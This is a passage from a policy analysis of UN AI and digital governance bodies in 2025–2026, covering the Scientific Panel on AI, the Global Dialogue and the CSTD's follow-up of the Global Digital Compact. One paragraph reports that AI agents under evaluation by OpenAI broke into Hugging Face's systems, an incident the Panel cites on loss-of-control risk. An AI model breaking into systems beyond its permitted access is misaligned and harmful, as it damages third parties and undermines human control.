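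The members met for the first time on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They had to settle their own working methods because governments had not agreed on any. When they were appointed, the United Kingdom had urged them to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. The co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

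The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. It warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that waiting for conclusive evidence could leave them no time to respond. Bengio went further in the press release, saying that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

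In an early critique, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will inherit this omission. He acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. His objection to the wording is fair, but his claim about its effect on policy is still a prediction.

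The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. By any of these counts, far more countries took part than the Commission has members.

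The European Union called the Global Dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Its results were modest. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the gaps in computing power, data and skills that determine which countries benefit. Few governments would dispute either point, so the consultations in 2027 will test the new forum more than this agreement did.

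The Panel's work has moved faster. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the Panel had published a brief on the incident. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its finding that stopping the breach did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The Panel released it as an advance unedited version, and Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

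### Could the Commission have done this work?

The Commission does not appear in the G77's statements, the elements paper, revisions 2 to 4 or the final resolution. Negotiators argued about government control and duplication only in general terms, so how their arguments apply to the Commission has to be inferred. They apply differently to scientific assessment than to discussion among governments.

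There is a strong case for a new body to do scientific assessment, because the Commission's members are states and they negotiate the text of its conclusions. The European Union argued against government influence over the Panel, and that argument would apply even more strongly to the Commission. States could conceivably have created an expert group under the Commission, but they would then have had to keep its findings separate from their own negotiations.

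The best reply comes from Oweke, who argues that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. The Commission could have provided regular contact between the two, but the Panel's co-chairs already have this through their meetings with the Assembly, where every state is present. Independence from governments is also only part of the problem. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, and placing the Panel under the Commission would not have changed that.

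Now that it exists, the Panel can also work faster than the Commission, which follows a yearly cycle and has no procedure for publishing a scientific brief within weeks of an incident. But the Panel was slow to set up, and its preliminary report came 21 months after the Compact was adopted. The Commission could have debated AI at its April 2025 session, and did take AI as its theme in 2026, although a debate would not have replaced an expert assessment.

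The arguments over where governments should discuss AI are more evenly balanced. Delegations made the main argument for using an existing body in 2024, when Switzerland warned that a more complex system would shut out small countries with few resources. The Dialogue does give small delegations another meeting to prepare for. The G77 countered in 2025 that a forum fitted around other initiatives could not give AI governance the attention it needed.

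Membership strengthens that answer. The G77 has 134 members, by Oweke's count, while the Commission has 43 seats for the whole world, so most developing countries would have had no vote there. Mishra and Manger (2025) note in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the Dialogue includes more than 100 countries that earlier AI processes, such as those of the G7 and G20, had largely left out. This advantage is limited because the Dialogue produces a summary and takes no binding decisions. It will matter more in 2027, when governments try to agree on common understandings.

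The Commission's development mandate could have appealed to the G77, which asked in March 2025 for both new bodies to concentrate on sustainable development. The Dialogue's agenda is wider and includes safe AI systems, human oversight and the compatibility of national rules. The Commission has stretched its mandate before, as when it appealed to social media companies, but technical safety would have been further from its experience.

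Non-governmental groups gain less from the Dialogue than its name suggests. They take part in its plenary, whereas at the Commission they can speak but states decide. Yet Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open", with "medium barriers" to meaningful civil society participation. Governments will also hold the 2027 consultations among themselves. The Commission's mixed working groups arguably gave a few of these organisations more influence over a text than they have in the Dialogue.

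The Commission would have had an administrative advantage because it already had a secretariat in UNCTAD. Mishra and Manger reported in September 2025 that the new digital office had secured only a handful of posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding, and they warned that technology industry donors could use their money to gain political influence. But the Commission has also relied on donors. Using it would have saved the cost of a separate meeting, though a panel of 40 experts would have needed money for staff and travel under either arrangement.

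Governments could still reduce the duplication without moving the Dialogue's mandate. The resolution already schedules the Dialogue alongside other UN meetings, but specifies which ones only for 2026 and 2027. In a later year when the Dialogue is in Geneva, the Assembly could schedule it alongside the Commission's annual session. Delegations could then attend both on one trip, and every UN member would still have a place in the AI discussion.

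## The Commission's part in following up the Compact, 2025–2026

The Compact asked the Commission to set up a working group on data governance and to consider how else it could help. The Commission had set up the group by April 2025. In response to the second request, it proposed that UN agencies carry out the Compact through the existing structures of the World Summit and report to the Commission on their progress. The General Assembly accepted much of this proposal in December 2025, at the end of its twenty-year review of the Summit, but kept responsibility for reviewing the Compact.

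### The April 2025 session

The Commission met from 7 to 11 April 2025, six and a half months after the Assembly adopted the Compact. Members spent a full day discussing the twenty years since the World Summit. They worked from a draft report by the secretariat, which had been consulting governments and others since September 2023. According to UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025), the secretariat proposed bringing the Summit's work closer to the Compact and strengthening governance frameworks, especially for AI. The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which nearly 50 UN organisations coordinate their Summit work, had already drawn up a matrix matching the Summit's action lines to the Compact's objectives.

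Members went further in the preamble to their draft resolution, recognising the importance of integrating the Compact's commitments "into the World Summit architecture" to avoid duplication (CSTD, *Report on the twenty-eighth session*, 2025). In practice, agencies would carry out the Compact mainly through the action lines and their associated meetings, without a second system.

The United States called a vote on the draft and lost 33 to 1. Konstantinos Komaitis writes in the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance* that the country had never done this in the Commission's twenty years of reviewing the Summit. The American delegation objected to references to the Sustainable Development Goals, climate change and gender, and said the process should not be linked to programmes "inconsistent with state sovereignty". Komaitis warns that the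 American retreat will help China and Russia bring the internet under government control. He may be right, but the vote is weak evidence about who should follow up the Compact, because the objections he quotes concerned other parts of the text.

### From ECOSOC's recommendations to the Assembly's decision

ECOSOC adopted the draft on 29 July 2025 as resolution 2025/18, by consensus and without discussion. CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025) summarises the resolution's recommendations for the twenty-year review. In paragraph 131, ECOSOC recommended that the agencies in charge of the action lines build the Compact's commitments into their work. In paragraph 133, it recommended that UNGIS write a joint road map for doing so and present it to the Commission in 2026.

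The Assembly concluded its review at a high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December 2025 and set out the results in resolution 80/173. *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, by IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, lists the Commission's twenty-year report among the documents the outcome builds on. The table compares ECOSOC's recommendations with the Assembly's decisions, as described in CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

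| Subject | ECOSOC's recommendation, July 2025 | Assembly's decision, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Action lines | Agencies build the Compact's commitments into their work | Agencies write a road map for each action line, linked to Compact commitments and development targets |
| UNGIS | Add more UN offices and, where appropriate, advice from outside government | Expand the membership and work more efficiently |
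| Joint road map | Integrate the Compact's commitments into the Summit's structures | Strengthen coherence between the Summit and the Compact |
| The Commission | Strengthen it as a place for governments to discuss technology and development | Reaffirm its existing role in following up the Summit |

The Commission's plan therefore kept its broad outline, but its aim weakened from integration to coherence. If agencies integrate the Compact into the Summit's structures, those structures become the main route for carrying it out, whereas coherence only requires the two processes to fit together. ECOSOC made a similar change in the preamble to its 2026 resolution, replacing the reference to integrating the Compact into the Summit's architecture with "ensuring coherence" between the Summit, the Compact and the UN's 2030 development agenda.

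Several participants had pressed for closer links. In a statement to the Commission's between-session panel, UNGIS asked for stronger alignment with the Compact and explicit recognition of its own role (CADE's *The United Nations Group on the Information Society highlights its system-wide coordination role*). The European Union had proposed road maps connecting the Summit, the Compact and the development goals.

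Governments argued more about the Internet Governance Forum and new UN work on AI training for developing countries. Some wanted the Forum to include a segment for governments, partly as an answer to the old call for enhanced cooperation, while others feared that this would change its open character. They settled on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" and made the Forum permanent. Some delegations thought the training work would duplicate existing programmes. The Assembly gave that work to an inter-agency group on AI, not to the Commission.

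The Assembly also decided that the Secretary-General will send the Commission its main report, on the Summit, every two years instead of annually, as he had since the early reviews. But the Commission will receive more material from other sources. The Forum must report to it every year, and in 2027 the Commission will receive the action line road maps, proposals on financing digital development and a review of the indicators used to measure digital development. The next review of the whole Summit will take place in 2035.

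Switzerland later called the outcome "a very valuable consensus". However, Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* lists explanations of position from the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, among others, with Saudi Arabia expressing reservations on various paragraphs.

### AI as the theme of the 2026 session

The Commission made AI its priority theme for the first time at its session of 20 to 24 April 2026, under the title "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence". On the first day, delegates discussed a report by the Secretary-General. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, briefed them, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the Scientific Panel's plans. UNCTAD had also scheduled a consultation between the co-chairs and member states for that afternoon (UNCTAD, 2026), so the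 session also served as preparation for the Dialogue in July.

Attendance reached well beyond the Commission's 43 members. Zhang Xian of China, who chaired the session, later told ECOSOC that participants had come from 95 countries (United Nations, 2026). They worried that AI could widen existing gaps in science and technology, and the Commission concluded that AI governance had to go together with training and fair access to digital infrastructure. In its account for a UN science forum, CSTD (2026) reports that speakers recognised the Commission as a "key platform" for dialogue on AI. This is weak evidence because the Commission is reporting praise for itself, but the co-chairs' presence shows that the new bodies found the session useful.

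In the draft resolution on the Summit, the members welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue as "platforms for evidence-based assessments and international cooperation" on AI governance. They did not claim the new bodies' work for the Commission. Their own proposals on AI followed the Commission's usual focus on development, calling for partnerships to give poorer countries access to open models, training data, computing power and skills.

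### The joint road map

The next day, 21 April, the Commission held the consultation on the road map that the Assembly had requested in paragraph 122 of resolution 80/173. UNCTAD presented the first version as that year's chair of UNGIS, together with the International Telecommunication Union as the group's secretariat. UNCTAD is also the Commission's secretariat, which made coordination easier but meant that critical questions had to come from the delegations.

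Most of the statements in CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026) are European, coming from Switzerland, Portugal, the United Kingdom, Austria and the European Union. The others are from the UN digital office and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. Switzerland welcomed the draft as a first step but wanted a "2.0 version" with more detailed timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes. The United Kingdom also asked for timelines and measurable outcomes, and for an analysis of the obstacles. Austria considered the draft a good starting point that agencies still had to make operational. The European Union regarded the matrix and the road map as a foundation and said the task now was "to move from mapping to implementation".

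Portugal objected instead that the draft in places went beyond what governments had agreed in December, and gave parts of the Summit's structure a more central role than the Assembly had given them. It wanted UNGIS to keep coordination among agencies separate from oversight by governments. The European Union's position was closer to the Commission's original plan. It wanted discussion with non-governmental groups to take place at the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum, while governments' follow-up and review "remain anchored in the CSTD".

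The UN digital office pointed out that UNGIS had listed the 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva as a milestone but left out the next one, in New York in 2027. The office also reminded delegates that the previous summer, the separate inter-agency group it co-chaired had sent the Commission its own map of how to carry out the Compact. The mapping was meant to prevent duplication, but two groups of UN agencies had each done it. Switzerland and Austria both asked the two groups to work together more closely.

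The Association for Progressive Communications thought the draft neglected the UN's human rights and gender equality bodies. It also wanted a larger role for national and regional internet governance forums and warned that coherence could otherwise remain "confined to boardrooms in Geneva and New York".

The consultation visibly influenced the draft resolution that the Commission adopted three days later. In paragraph 69, members called on UNGIS to submit an updated road map every year with "detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets", a list that closely follows Switzerland's request. Members only "took note" of the first version, a neutral phrase that implies no approval. The Commission cannot force an agency to meet a target, but it can now ask each year why one was missed, provided that UNGIS sets targets precise enough to check.

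### A 2006 mandate for a 2024 agreement

Members went further in paragraph 60 of the same draft, reaffirming the Commission's role, "as set forth in Council resolution 2006/46", in following up the Summit, "as well as in the follow-up and review process" of the Compact. Read literally, this wording attributes both roles to the 2006 resolution, which ECOSOC adopted eighteen years before the Compact.

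The wording probably results from editing. Paragraph 27 of the 2025 draft cited the 2006 mandate, which covered only the Summit, and paragraph 135 dealt separately with the Commission's role in the Compact. The 2026 resolution has only 77 paragraphs, and Zhang told ECOSOC that the session had "streamlined" the text. Joining the two passages would have made the 2006 mandate appear to cover both the Summit and the Compact.

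The Commission has a smaller role in the Compact itself. It is one of several contributors to the Assembly's high-level meeting, but it is not responsible for preparing the meeting and has no power to approve its conclusions. ECOSOC cannot enlarge this role by citing its own 2006 resolution, because the Compact is the Assembly's agreement.

A better argument for a Commission role is that governments recognised in the Compact ECOSOC's part in reviewing progress on digital divides, and ECOSOC may ask the Commission, its subsidiary, to help. The Commission has also been following the Compact in practice. Gill updated members on its progress in April 2026, having also addressed them a year earlier. Paragraph 60 supports this kind of regular discussion but does not make the Commission the Compact's reviewing body.

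No delegation recorded an objection to paragraph 60. According to CSTD, Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gender digital divide, and Paraguay also stated its position on references to the 2030 Agenda. The United States made a general statement before the Commission adopted the draft, but the session's report records no vote, unlike in 2025. The American business association USCIB was satisfied with the result, which it considered in line with its digital policy objectives.

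ECOSOC adopted the text on 21 July 2026, again without a vote, as resolution 2026/13, *Assessment of the progress made* (2026). No delegation objected when the presiding officer asked, and none, including the United States, spoke before or after the decision. This lack of opposition allows the Commission to continue, though states that saw little at stake in paragraph 60 could still contest it when they prepare the Compact's review.

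### The working group on data governance

The road map depends mostly on UN agencies, but data governance requires governments and others to reach agreement inside the Commission. They failed to do so in the two earlier groups on enhanced cooperation. States had a small majority in those groups, whereas the new data governance group has 27 state and 27 non-state members. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, a vice-chair of the Commission, leads the new group.

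The group works along four tracks, one for each subject that governments listed in the Compact. When Patriota reported on its progress in April 2026, only India, Burkina Faso and the Commission's Gender Advisory Board responded.

The Commission's texts show how far apart the starting points are. For its 2027 session, it chose the theme "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship", which reflects many developing countries' concern that a few states and companies gain most of the value from data. Yet in resolution 2026/13, ECOSOC also highlighted "data free flow with trust", a phrase that Japan brought into the G20 in 2019 to promote open data flows between countries, and added that these flows should respect "applicable legal frameworks". Governments that restrict data exports and governments that oppose such restrictions can both accept that wording. The working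 group will be more useful than the annual resolution only if it can say which restrictions are justified, or at least set out the options clearly.

The data group also faces the question of whether governments need a new institution, a version of which its predecessors could not resolve. In the Compact, governments invited the group to make recommendations on "equitable and interoperable data governance arrangements", and some members may want those arrangements to include a new UN process. The European Union refused to support an intergovernmental framework for data in 2024. The group could still make progress on shared principles or technical compatibility while leaving that question open, much as the Commission's first working group improved the Internet Governance Forum without giving it new powers.

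As of early December 2026, the group's report was not yet due at the Assembly. Zhang told ECOSOC that the Commission would examine a progress report at its session of 19 to 23 April 2027 and then send it to the Assembly's eighty-first session, which ends that September. This would meet the Compact's deadline with about five months to spare.

ECOSOC has made the duty to report firmer. Governments only "encouraged" the group to report in the Compact, whereas ECOSOC "requests" it to do so in resolution 2026/13. In the companion resolution on science and technology, however, ECOSOC encourages the Commission, rather than the group, to report on the group's progress. Under either wording, a progress report is enough, even if it records disagreement. Meeting the deadline would therefore show that the Commission can run the process on time, but the report's content will be better evidence of whether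 the Commission was the right host.

### The 2027 review of the Compact

The Assembly decided in the Compact to hold the high-level review during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. The Compact sets no month or day, and ECOSOC did not alter the timing in July 2026. A meeting in May 2027 would fall in the previous session, so it could help to prepare the review but could not be the review unless the Assembly changed its decision. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is also separate from the review.

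At its April 2027 session, the Commission should have much of the evidence the review will need: the updated joint road map, the road maps for each action line, the proposals on financing and the data group's report. But ECOSOC decided that, from 2028, the Commission would revisit its resolution on the Summit every two years, "unless otherwise agreed". Members will therefore discuss progress in 2027 but are not due to negotiate a new text that year. The provisional agenda lists a report by the Secretary-General only under the data governance theme, not under the item on the Summit.

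If the Assembly holds its review in late 2027, the Commission can contribute reports and a record of its discussions, but its members will probably not have reached a new agreement on how well governments and agencies have carried out the Compact. If the Assembly waits until after the Commission's spring session in 2028, members could negotiate that assessment first. They could also move the work forward to April 2027, which would give the Assembly an agreed text in either case.
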